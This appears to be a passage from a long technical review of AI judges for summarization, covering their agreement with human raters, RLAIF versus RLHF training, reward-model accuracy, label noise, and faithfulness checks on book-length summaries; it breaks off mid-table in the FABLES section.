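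The measure here is correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when neither helps predict the other.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | One expert and the other experts | One crowdworker and the other crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
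| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

A developer would call this judge promising based on the experts' scores alone but reject it based on the crowd's alone. A better model would not have resolved this disagreement. When Narayanan went from a 0.5-billion-parameter judge to a 32-billion-parameter one, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd never passed about 0.05. The experts' average scores predicted the crowd's no better than the judge did.

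A ceiling calculation does not reveal this, because the crowdworkers were consistent with one another. On coherence, their consistency implies that an ideal judge could reach a correlation of 0.91 with the crowd's average, slightly above the 0.89 possible with the experts' average. The real judge's correlation was 0.03 with the crowd's average and 0.57 with the experts'.

Narayanan found that the summarizer accounted for 18–34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The article being summarized accounted for 11–16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, but that doesn't help someone choose between two summaries of the same article.

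It is unclear what the crowdworkers were agreeing about. The source article explains too little of the variation in scores to account for how well they predicted one another, so they must have shared opinions about individual summaries that neither the experts nor the judge held. Narayanan leaves the cause open and warns against blaming poor crowd work, noting that SummEval screened its crowdworkers. The crowdworkers also scored in a single round, while the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's first scores, which probably raised the experts' agreement in the table.

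A clerical error could produce the same pattern. If SummEval's crowd scores were attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles, crowdworkers would still agree with each other, and their scores would still vary by article but not by summarizer. Narayanan's statistical checks compared agreement within each group with published values, and this mix-up would not change that agreement. This is only a guess, but a developer who finds a correlation near zero should read a few dozen of the summaries and their scores before drawing conclusions about the judge or the people.

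Measured against the experts' scores, the judge did about as well as a single expert on relevance (close to coverage) but much worse on consistency (another name for faithfulness). The experts' second round probably explains some of that gap. Using a larger judge did not close the gap, since the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions both reached 0.64 on consistency, slightly above the largest version.

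Few developers could repeat this check on existing data. Narayanan examined 13 datasets for testing judges, and only SummEval had the data needed to compare two groups of raters summary by summary. Many of the others had only one group of raters or had merged the raters' scores.

### What people mean by a faithful summary

Agreement also depends on the instructions each side was given. Stiennon and colleagues asked their contractors to compare summaries on six qualities, generally giving more weight to those listed first: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. A contractor who preferred a clear summary with a small error to a muddled but accurate one could have been following the instructions. PaLM 2's prompt defined accuracy in similar terms but did not rank the criteria by importance or mention style. The judge and raters disagreed on 22% of pairs, and some of those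 disagreements may reflect the different instructions rather than mistakes. The labels also don't show how often the judge or the raters noticed an unsupported claim.

Other datasets ask only about faithfulness, usually under a strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people apply that rule when they give a summary a single label. Five open models judged each sentence as 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful. For a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence, the strict rule gives the lowest score, 0, while an overall impression is closer to the average, 0.67. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the lowest score or the average correlated better with the human labels.

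On two of four benchmarks, averaging the sentence scores gave higher correlations with human labels than the strict rule for all five judges. On the other two, averaging gave equal or higher correlations for most of them. The correlations were modest. On HaluEval, the largest benchmark, the best judge's sentence scores correlated with the human labels at 0.47 when averaged and 0.39 under the strict rule.

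A poor judge could produce the same result even if people applied the rule perfectly, because a single false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but only slightly changes the average. To test this, a human annotator labeled 492 sentences. The most accurate judge disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the least accurate on up to 29%. Zhang and colleagues calculated that these error rates were too low to explain the result.

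Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that people had labeled faithful although all five judges rejected at least one sentence. These made up 40% of the summaries labeled faithful in a benchmark of 644 summaries from sources other than CNN/DailyMail. An annotator reviewed a sample and confirmed that 22 of its 28 rejected sentences were unfaithful. If that rate holds for the rest, roughly three in ten of the benchmark's faithful labels are wrong. In the CNN/DailyMail benchmark, the judges flagged only 2% of the summaries labeled faithful in this way, so the problem varies greatly between datasets. HaluEval is weaker evidence than its 20,000 examples suggest, because leftover web-page text, which a reader might reasonably ignore, was common among its errors.

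Human labels on whole summaries can make the wrong judge look best. If people accept a summary despite one false sentence, a judge that rejects it for that sentence will score lower on agreement than one that misses the error. A developer who picks judges by this agreement will tend to pick lenient ones, then train a summarizer on labels that miss such errors.

### Asking about one fact at a time

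People agree much more often when the question is narrow. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026) had an AI judge (Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters) check meeting summaries fact by fact. Two annotators then independently relabeled 741 of the judge's decisions without seeing its answers, and gave a one-line reason for each. Under the strict guidelines, "around 25 euros" in the transcript did not support "exactly 25 euros", and a proposal did not count as a decision.

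Most facts in the summaries were true, so an annotator who called everything supported would have agreed with the judge about 79% of the time on a random sample. Sood and colleagues therefore aimed to sample equal numbers of facts that the judge had accepted and rejected. They also reported Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

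If chance alone would give 50% agreement, 81% agreement is a kappa of 0.62, and raters who agree on 75% of summary pairs have a kappa of 0.50.

| Question | Two annotators | Judge and each annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary include this fact from the human-written one? | 0.79 | 0.76 and 0.71 |
| Did the human-written summary treat this fact as worth recording? | 0.84 | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| Does the transcript support this fact? | 0.80 | 0.62 and 0.57 |

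The judge came close to the annotators on the first question but was clearly worse than them on the other two. Comparisons of whole summaries could easily hide a shortfall like this, because people disagree about them so much that a mediocre judge can do as well as a person.

The judge also erred mostly by accepting unsupported facts. On faithfulness, when the two annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge had accepted an unsupported fact 32 times and rejected a supported one only twice. The sample contained at most 125 facts that the judge had called supported, so both annotators rejected at least a quarter of them. A developer could trust this judge when it rejected a fact but not when it accepted one, a difference that the raw agreement of about 80% on faithfulness doesn't show.

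### A judge that caught more than its annotators

In one comparison, GPT-4o judged summaries of customer-support cases at Airbnb more accurately than human annotators did (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*). Both applied the same yes-or-no criteria to 522 cases, and the human answer was the majority of three passes. An expert auditor's labels counted as correct.

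The judge was 93.5% accurate at deciding whether a summary was truthful, and the annotators were 92.9% accurate. The published figures imply that only about 5% of the summaries were untruthful, so an evaluator that approved every summary would have scored about 95%, more than either.

The judge and the annotators also differ in recall, the share of faulty summaries that an evaluator flags, and precision, the share of flagged summaries that are faulty. These definitions assume that the paper's figures treat faults as the thing to detect. The paper doesn't state this, but the figures make little sense otherwise. On that reading, the judge flagged 73% of the untruthful summaries, and the annotators flagged 46%. Of the summaries the judge flagged, 41% were untruthful, compared with 33% for the annotators.

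Evidence like this could show that a judge extends human oversight, since the judge caught faults that the annotators missed. But it rests on about 25 untruthful summaries, of which the judge found roughly 18 and the annotators 11 or 12. Wu and colleagues do not report how many of these both found, so the annotators may have caught some that the judge missed. There was also only one auditor, so any habit that the auditor shared with GPT-4o would count as accuracy.

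The judge in the meeting study did worse than people, unlike Airbnb's. The two studies used different judges and tasks, but their human annotators also worked differently. The meeting annotators checked one fact at a time and had to justify every answer, while Airbnb's annotators answered broad questions about whole cases. Whether a judge beats people depends partly on how carefully the people work, so a developer should compare it with the raters it would replace.

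### Raters who use AI themselves

All these comparisons assume that the human labels came from humans. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, found that some did not. Contractors who improve OpenAI's models, in part by rating ChatGPT's answers, told Cox that colleagues had been fired for using AI to do the work. One said they saw it "all the time". Another admitted doing it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work.

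An internal document forbids contractors who review others' work from using AI, including Grammarly and translation tools. It also tells them not to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead. Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work.

The report rests on internal documents and a handful of anonymous contractors, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. Even a modest amount would distort an agreement test. Suppose a judge agrees with real human choices 78% of the time and with another AI model's choices 90% of the time. If a fifth of the supposedly human labels came from that other model, measured agreement would be

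0.8 × 78% + 0.2 × 90% = 80.4%

That 2.4-point gain would occur without any improvement in the judge, yet it is larger than the 1.9 points PaLM 2 gained from using the best prompt instead of the plainest one. If several raters used the same model, they would also agree with each other more often, which would raise the apparent human ceiling along with the judge's score.

Careless raters, by contrast, lower the measured agreement. One contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox of either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. If a tenth of the raters' labels were random, the same judge's agreement with them would fall from 78% to about 75%.

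It is hard to tell when human raters have used AI to choose between two summaries, because a choice contains no wording or punctuation to examine. The rater's speed may be the only clue. Asking for a short written reason gives reviewers something to read, though a model can write that too. OpenAI's 2020 labels are less likely to have this problem because the company collected them before chatbots were widely available. Anyone collecting new human labels to test an AI judge has to establish that people made the choices themselves.

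### A checklist for an agreement figure

Before relying on an agreement figure, a developer should be able to answer four questions.

- Which people? Record who labeled the sample, how they were trained and what was done to prevent AI use. Have a second group, such as experts in the subject, label some of the same summaries. Keep each person's labels separate, because merging them hides disagreements between groups.
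- Which pairs? Draw them at random from the pairs the judge will label for training, and report agreement on close pairs separately. At 78% agreement, a sample of 500 pairs has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way.
- Which criterion? Give people and the judge the same question, and collect faithfulness labels for each sentence or fact. Where errors are rare, report how many the judge caught and how many of its alarms were false.
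- What ceiling? Have at least two people label the same pairs independently, and compare the judge with their agreement on those pairs rather than with a figure from another test. To look for biases that the people share with the judge, have an expert check a sample of the pairs on which everyone agreed.

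## Training a summarizer on model labels

An AI judge's agreement with human raters only loosely predicts whether its labels will train a good summarizer. Lee and colleagues trained some summarizers on PaLM 2's labels and others on the choices of OpenAI's raters, then had new raters compare the resulting summaries. They used the judge either to label pairs of summaries for a reward model or to score each new summary directly.

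### Training through a reward model

The first route keeps the three stages of RLHF. The judge labels a fixed set of summary pairs once, and a reward model learns to reproduce the judge's soft labels.

A reward model trained this way approximates the judge with less compute. Lee and colleagues built theirs from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the same size as the summarizer, while the judge was PaLM 2 Large. The reward model scores summaries without being given criteria or generating a rationale, so it may lose some of the distinctions the judge could make.

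During reinforcement learning, the summarizer receives a single reward for the whole summary, after the last token. A second network, the value model, predicts that reward from the text so far. Training makes tokens more likely when the reward exceeds the prediction and less likely when it falls short. If the gymnastics summary earns a good reward despite its claim about San Jose, the claim becomes more likely along with the rest of the summary. Only other samples that omit the claim and score higher can correct this.

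The reward model also goes stale as the summarizer gradually starts to write summaries unlike those in the labeled pairs. For example, if none of the labeled summaries ended with an invented question, the reward model was never trained to give such endings low scores. It may score them highly because good summaries often end with the poster's real question.

One remedy is to pause training occasionally, label pairs from the current summarizer and train a new reward model, but this takes time. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, collect labels continuously instead. At each step the current model writes two answers, the judge picks one, and a DPO update follows immediately. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, points out that human labels would be prohibitively expensive for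 this method. In practice, therefore, fresh labels throughout training have to come from a model judge.

### Scoring each summary directly

The second route, direct scoring, also drops the reward model. The judge reads the post and one new summary and rates it from 1, "awful", to 10, "perfect". As with the pairwise labels, Lee and colleagues used the probability of each number instead of the number the judge would write:

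s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose the judge gives the accurate gymnastics summary a 20% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 30% of an 8. Its score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1. Rescaled so that 1 becomes −1 and 10 becomes 1, the reward is (7.1 − 5.5) / 4.5 = 0.36. Now suppose the San Jose summary gets 10% for a 5, 30% for a 6, 40% for a 7 and 20% for an 8. That comes to 6.7, or a reward of 0.27. The likeliest number is 7 in both cases, so a developer who recorded only the written digit would lose the difference. (Some models split "10" into two tokens. A scale that stops at 9 avoids having to combine their probabilities.)

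A judge that scores every summary too high does no harm by itself, because training compares each reward with an expected one. Small random differences between scores can do more harm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common newer algorithm, samples several summaries of each document and divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. A group with scores between 7.0 and 7.1 therefore changes the summarizer about as much as a group with scores between 3 and 9, even if the 0.1-point difference is noise.

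The prompt for direct scoring described only the two ends of the scale and named no criteria. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) scores the SummEval summaries with the same probability weighting, but its prompt asks about one criterion at a time and defines all five levels of the scale.

A developer needs to measure a judge's agreement with people using the prompt that will supply the reward, because testing the judge on pairs does not test how it scores single summaries. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), the ratings of two answers disagreed with the ranking between them in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI. Scoring may still be the better method. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that it agreed with people more than comparing did.

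### What the two routes cost

With a reward model, the judge finishes labeling before reinforcement learning begins, so a developer can afford a large judge and can reuse its labels for any number of training runs. At the earlier illustrative prices ($1 and $5 per million tokens), labeling OpenAI's whole dataset costs a little under $400.

In direct scoring, the judge scores every summary that the summarizer writes during training. Lee and colleagues trained on about 117,000 posts for eight passes, which requires roughly 935,000 scores. With a 450-token prompt, these would cost about $425 at the same prices, close to the cost of the labels. But the developer pays this again for every run, and pays eight times as much if the algorithm samples eight summaries of each post. Training also has to wait for the judge. For these reasons, Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge for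 direct scoring. A judge that small costs no more to run than the reward model it replaces, so the developer saves the cost of labeling and of training a reward model.

### How the summarizers compared

The summarizer was PaLM 2 Extra-Small, first trained to imitate Reddit users' own summaries. The raters saw a post with summaries from several summarizers and ranked the summaries without ties. Three raters ranked each set of summaries, and the experiments used about 2,000 sets in all. Agreement among the raters was between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

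| Comparison | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against the supervised baseline | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF against the supervised baseline | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| RLAIF with the small judge against the supervised baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scoring with the small judge against the supervised baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Direct scoring against RLAIF, both with the small judge | 60% | 56% |
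| RLHF plus AI labels against RLHF alone | 48% | 46% |

Raters liked the two main summarizers equally well, and the difference between 71% and 73% was not statistically significant. However, a language model helped select even the RLHF summarizer, which was trained on human labels. For every summarizer, Lee and colleagues picked four versions from different points in training, had a language model compare their summaries with the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples before choosing one.

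Longer summaries account for much of the gain. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and RLHF summaries 161, compared with 132 for the baseline. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts a summary's chance of winning from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used its prediction for equal lengths. The correction lowers RLAIF's win rate against the baseline from 71% to 59%. It may remove some real improvement in quality, since a longer summary can cover more of the post.

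The length-corrected win rate of 47% is weak evidence that RLAIF is worse than RLHF. When one summary is twice as long as another, the ratio of their lengths is 2 or 0.5, depending on which is the numerator, and those average 1.25. Two summarizers with identical habits would therefore have an average ratio above 1, and the fitted curve can put the one in the numerator slightly below 50% at equal lengths.

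Results also varied between comparisons. RLHF had a corrected win rate of 61% in the main experiment and 67% in the mixed-label experiment. RLAIF with the large judge and the best prompt scored 71% (59% corrected) in one comparison and 67% (63% corrected) in another. Whether the raters or the training runs caused this variation, a gap of a few points between rows of the table is weak evidence of a real difference. Head-to-head results are more reliable because the same raters saw both summaries side by side.

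By that standard, the advantage of direct scoring looks real, at least before the length correction. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring helps because no information is lost in a reward model and there is no reward model to go stale. Another possible cause is that scoring avoids position bias, the small judge's main weakness. No experiment distinguished between these explanations.

Adding AI labels to human ones did not help. A reward model trained on both kinds produced a summarizer that beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest other ways to combine the two, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the resulting summaries.

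### A weak judge that taught as well as a strong one

The small judge agreed with raters on 62.7% of pairs and the large one on 78.0%, yet the summarizers trained on their labels both had a corrected win rate of 59%. The uncorrected win rates, 68% and 71%, were also too close to tell apart. Based on agreement alone, one would have expected a much bigger gap.

Random errors in the labels partly cancel during training, because the reward model has to find features that predict labels across thousands of pairs, and random errors follow no pattern it can learn. The small judge mostly erred by favoring whichever summary came second. Showing it each pair in both orders turned many of those errors into labels near 50–50, which hardly affect the reward model. The reward model trained on the judge's labels agreed with raters 66.4% of the time, more often than the judge did, though the two were measured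 on different pairs.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much random label error training can tolerate. To get labels with a known error rate, they treated a large reward model's choices between Reddit summaries as correct, then randomly corrupted some of them. They trained a smaller summarizer on the corrupted labels with DPO and used the same reward model to compare its summaries with those of the supervised baseline.

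Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong. With error rates below 30%, a ten-point increase in error lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, the summarizer became worse than the baseline, and a stronger penalty for drifting from the baseline did not fix this. If every disagreement with human raters were an error, the large judge's error rate would be 22% and the small judge's 37%, both below the range where the win rate fell fastest.

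All the errors that Gao and colleagues introduced were unbiased, meaning that they favored no particular kind of summary. Errors with a pattern behave differently. Suppose that in 24% of pairs, the main difference is that one summary adds an unsupported reason, such as living in San Jose. A noisy judge is right 63% of the time on every kind of pair. A more polished judge is right 90% of the time elsewhere but picks the unsupported reason in 60% of these pairs. Its overall accuracy is

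0.76 × 0.90 + 0.24 × 0.40 = 78%

A reward model trained on the noisy judge's labels learns to score invented reasons lower, because the faithful summary wins 63% of the pairs in which the other summary invents a reason. Training on the better judge's labels has the opposite effect, and adding more labels from that judge only strengthens the preference for invented reasons.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies the preference. Lee and colleagues gave the reward a weight of 0.95 and the drift penalty a weight of 0.05. Training to the theoretical optimum of that objective would raise the odds in a label to the power 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. A 60% preference for the summary with the invented reason means odds of 1.5 to 1. Since 1.5 to the 19th power is about 2,200, that summary's likelihood relative to the faithful one would rise about 2,200-fold from where it started. Real training moves in that direction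 but stops well before the optimum. A slight, consistent bias can therefore do more harm than a lot of noise.

The small judge's result suggests that its errors were mostly noise, or that raters shared any remaining bias. The summarizer may also have been too small to improve much under any judge, in which case the experiment could not have shown that better labels help.

### More accurate reward models, no better summaries

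The reward model trained on human labels matched the raters' choice in 79.3% of held-out human comparisons, versus 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. Despite this five-point advantage, using the human-label reward model to train a summarizer did not produce better summaries.

The reward model trained on human labels probably scored better partly because the test labels came from the same contractors as its training labels. It could gain accuracy by learning those contractors' habits, including their preference for longer summaries. Different raters compared the finished summarizers, and they may not have shared all of those habits.

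That explanation does not apply to a second pair of reward models, because both were trained on AI labels. One used labels from the plain prompt and the other used labels from the detailed prompt with a rationale. The plain prompt's labels agreed with human raters slightly less often (76.1% against 78.0%), but its reward model was more accurate (77.9% against 74.2%). Raters still preferred the summarizer trained with the detailed prompt in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after correcting for length.

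Accuracy counts a pair as correct whether the reward model's two scores differ by 0.01 or by 2, but the size of the difference affects what the summarizer learns. A reward model that orders most pairs correctly gives the summarizer almost nothing to learn from if it scores everything the summarizer currently writes nearly the same. One that makes more mistakes may still train it well if they are all on pairs that hardly differ. Accuracy also doesn't measure how well the reward model scores summaries from the model being trained. OpenAI's test pairs came from models of 2020, whereas training requires scores for summaries written since.

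*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies that found the same mismatch, in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models. Lee and colleagues conclude that the way to assess a reward model is to train with it and have people evaluate the result. Developers therefore still need a trial run, even when a reward model scores well on a fixed set of pairs.

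### What raters could tell from short posts

Raters could check these summaries in full, so the experiment could have shown that AI labels produced plainly worse ones. Raters had no overall preference, but the two summarizers can still make different errors. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the RLHF summarizer sometimes invented plausible facts where the RLAIF one did not, such as an age of 20 for a poster who had given no age. The RLAIF summarizer wrote more run-on sentences and sometimes ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post had asked no such question. When raters blindly scored 70 pairs for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences were not statistically significant, though a sample that small would reveal only a large difference in the rate of rare errors.

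One of the published examples shows how easily such an error goes unnoticed. A teenager buys a used computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor from someone else for about 2,000. The RLHF summary gives both prices correctly. The RLAIF summary prices the computer at 7,000 kroner, and the paper bolds that figure as one of the details that make the RLAIF summary better than the baseline's.

### The stronger-teacher objection

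Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that AI feedback often looks effective only because the judge is a stronger model than the one that wrote the training examples. Chatbots are commonly trained to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then to learn from GPT-4's preferences. In their experiments, the second step raised win rates by more than ten points for most models. But models that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better, and adding GPT-4's feedback to those models improved them little or not at all.

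Sharma and colleagues argue that imitation did well because preference labels can only rank what the student already writes. If the student's answers are mediocre and the teacher's are good, choosing the better of two mediocre answers teaches less than copying a good one. They used the same model, with the same prompt, to give the feedback and to grade the results. This should have favored the models trained on feedback, which makes imitation's strong results more convincing.

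Lee and colleagues' experiment fits the pattern. Their baseline imitated summaries written by Reddit users, which were weak examples, since raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to them 79% of the time. PaLM 2 Large could presumably have written better ones. At the illustrative prices, writing one summary of a post costs about $0.0006, roughly a seventh of the price of one careful preference label. Lee and colleagues did not train a summarizer on such model-written examples, so their main result can't show that the preferences were necessary.

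That paper's best evidence against this objection is its same-size results. A summarizer improved when trained on labels from a judge no bigger than itself, so a much larger model was not needed. However, the judge had gone through general instruction training and may still have been the better summarizer. A test on helpful dialogue avoids this problem because the judge and the starting model were identical. The model trained with direct scoring still won 66% of comparisons with the starting model. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that a more capable model does not always give much better feedback, although its weak judge first learns from human labels.

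These replies show that feedback can help without a stronger model. They don't show whether feedback works better than imitating a stronger model when one is available. Answering that for summaries requires training a summarizer each way and comparing the results.

### Preferences against imitation

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, compared two ways of training a summarizer on model labels. They collected summaries from 13 models for seven kinds of documents, from news stories to medical papers, and had Llama 3 models score them. They then trained one version of Llama 3 8B to imitate the highest-scoring summary of each document and another with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring summaries.

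Training on preferences clearly worked better than imitation. Averaged over four qualities, the untrained model scored 0.648, the imitator 0.651 and the DPO model 0.723. The imitator became more faithful but covered less and copied more sentences from the source. However, Llama 3 70B both supplied the feedback and graded the results, and people did not evaluate the imitators, which weakens the comparison.

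Crowdworkers evaluated only 70 summaries from each summarizer below, with three workers per task. Faithfulness is the share of summary sentences that the source supports, coverage is the share of key facts that the summary includes, and conciseness is the share of summary sentences that contain a key fact.

| Feedback used to train Llama 3 8B | Feedback's correlation with human scores | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness |
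|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.902 | 0.636 | 0.784 |
| 8B judge, one overall score | 0.36 | 0.868 | 0.669 | 0.826 |
| 70B judge, one overall score | 0.47 | 0.947 | 0.675 | 0.840 |
| 70B judge, one score per quality | 0.59 | 0.925 | 0.664 | 0.869 |
| 70B judge, sentence by sentence and fact by fact | 0.65 | 0.980 | 0.697 | 0.959 |
| Llama 3 70B itself, no preference training | – | 0.953 | 0.659 | 0.792 |

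The 8B model trained on the most detailed feedback beat the 70B model on all three qualities. It would be unlikely to do that by imitating the 70B model's ordinary summaries, so the stronger-teacher objection does not explain this result well. The judge probably contributed more by checking single sentences than it would have by writing summaries.

The same-size judge's results are a reason for caution about Lee and colleagues' finding. Training with that judge made summaries more complete and more concise but less faithful, and the average of the three qualities still rose, from 0.774 to 0.787. The drop in faithfulness is small for a sample of 70, but faithfulness also fell in the automated evaluation of 1,400 documents, from 0.864 to 0.836. Raters asked only which summary was better overall might well have preferred the less faithful ones. A same-size judge's 59% win rate in such comparisons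 could therefore come with a similar loss of faithfulness.

Scoring each quality separately matched human judgments better than giving one overall score, but it didn't produce a better summarizer. Song and colleagues attribute this to the preference pairs used in training. When the 70B judge gave coarse scores, it rated nearly everything written by a modern language model highly, and with one score per quality, 81% of the rejected summaries came from older systems. The 8B model already wrote like a modern one, so it had little to learn from those pairs. Checking summaries sentence by sentence cut that share to 31%, so the model learned mostly from flaws in fluent summaries.

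Training on labels for only one quality can lower another. In the automated evaluation, training on conciseness alone lowered coverage by 0.090, and training on coverage alone lowered faithfulness by 0.018. The choice of algorithm also mattered. When Song and colleagues used their best feedback with a reward model and reinforcement learning, the average score fell to 0.619, below the untrained model's 0.632. They attribute this to the difficulty of reducing several qualities to one reward score, though the set-up also differed from DPO's in other ways.

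AI feedback also beat human feedback in this study, but the AI-labeled dataset was larger. About 1,000 human-labeled examples raised the automated average to 0.666, and 5,000 AI-labeled pairs raised it to 0.702. Fine-grained human labels of this kind had cost more than $30,000 for 2,025 summaries, which explains why the datasets were not the same size. Most of the benefit of AI labels came early, since 13,000 pairs raised the average to 0.707 and 92,000 raised it only to 0.735.

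### Who evaluates the newer summarizers

Few later projects have used human raters on the scale that Lee and colleagues did. Nguyễn and Sie (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, repeated the method on three other model families and reported improvement in all of them. They measured it with ROUGE and BERTScore, which compare a summary with the one the Reddit user wrote. Raters usually preferred the trained summarizers' summaries to the users' own, so a closer match to the users' summaries is poor evidence of quality.

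In other papers, model judges do much of the grading. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares Reddit summarizers using a judge that writes one sentence of explanation and then picks a winner. In *SAW* (2026), a Gemini 3 Flash judge is given the post and a human-written summary, and a summarizer's output must include everything central in the human summary to get top marks. The human summary gives the judge a fixed standard, but it also means a summarizer is penalized for leaving out what a Reddit user happened to mention.

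Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, replaced the judge's preference labels with a reward for matching topics. A 7-billion-parameter model lists the topics of each source document and of the summary, and the reward measures how well the summary's topics match the sources'. The paper reports gains on word overlap, topic match and a language model's score. A summary could match every topic and still contain false claims, so faithfulness needs a separate check.

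Human annotators sometimes check a model's labels afterwards. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a project that condenses records about a user into a short profile, human annotators verified the scores and reasons that OpenAI's o1 had given. This is cheaper than grading from scratch, but an annotator who has just read a plausible reason may be inclined to accept it.

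*SUMFORU* (Feng and Jiang, 2025) trains a summarizer to condense Amazon reviews for a particular shopper, and uses two judges and three human annotators. The summarizer was trained first to imitate Qwen3-235B and then on preference labels from the same model, so a stronger judge can't explain any gain from the second step. The annotators ranked the summaries for ten products and placed the version trained on preferences first 80% of the time.

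The judges disagreed about whether the summarizer's claims were faithful to the reviews. The score from Qwen3-235B, which had supplied the rewards, fell from 0.531 after imitation to 0.429 after preference training, while the score from gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.532 to 0.642. The annotators' ratings did not settle the disagreement, because they rated trustworthiness only for the summary they had ranked first, and ten products are too few to reveal an uncommon error. Feng and Jiang acknowledge that it is circular to use language models to both train and grade a summarizer.

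A summary can also be evaluated by how well it helps a model reconstruct the original text. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a 2-billion-parameter model to summarize the long histories that AI agents build up while they search the web or write code. During training, a second model receives the summary and a history with half its blocks hidden, and tries to reconstruct the missing parts. A judge then checks whether each reconstruction matches the original passage, without having to rate the summary itself. The reward is based on these comparisons, minus a penalty for length.

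The researchers tested the summarizer by giving agents summaries in place of their full histories. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, the agent solved 59% with the trained summarizer, 51% with the same model before training and 63% with the full history. The score did not depend on whether a rater or judge liked the summaries, and omissions that made the agent fail lowered it. However, this test only detects errors that affect the task, and most summaries written for people have no such test.

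## Judging summaries of documents too long for raters to read

Few developers will pay raters to spend days reading a novel or a court file in order to compare two summaries in minutes. An AI judge that could find the errors in such summaries would therefore extend oversight to documents too long for raters to read. But developers lack someone who knows what the document says, and they need such a person to test whether the judge can find the errors.

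### Readers who already knew the book

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by hiring 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. These readers listed fiction published in 2023 or 2024, and the researchers bought 26 of the books, which averaged 121,000 tokens. Five language models summarized each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They gave reasons and quotations, and could look things up in the text.

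Labeling five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200, or $40 a summary and about $1.65 a claim. The readers had already read the book, so reading it added no cost.

The books also had to be new. Models' training data includes famous books and much writing about them, so a judge could check a claim about *Hamlet* from memory and might appear to have read the text carefully. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) tested two commercial models on 25 well-known books and found that, for several classics including *Hamlet*, summaries written from memory often beat summaries written from the full text.

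In FABLES, Claude 3 Opus wrote the most faithful summaries. Readers marked 91% of its claims as faithful, compared with 69–78% for the other four models. Kim and colleagues then classified 205 of the false claims. Most misdescribed an event, a character's situation or a relationship. For half of the 205, readers had to infer that the claim was wrong, because no passage directly contradicted it. One summary gave the wrong reason for suspecting a woman's abusive ex-boyfriend of murder. It said he becomes a suspect because the murders are so meticulous, but in the book he becomes a suspect because he abused her.

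### What the judges found in 2024

Kim and colleagues tested AI judges on seven of the books, using 654 claims that readers had marked faithful and 69 that they had marked unfaithful. Each judge saw one claim at a time, either alone or with the reader's own quotations, five passages found by keyword search, or the entire book.

The paper reports separate F1 scores for true and false claims. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. From the two scores, readers can estimate how many true claims the judge marked false and how many false claims it marked true.

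| What the judge saw | F1 on false claims | False claims caught, of 69 | True claims wrongly flagged, of 654 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.17 | about 55 | about 534 |
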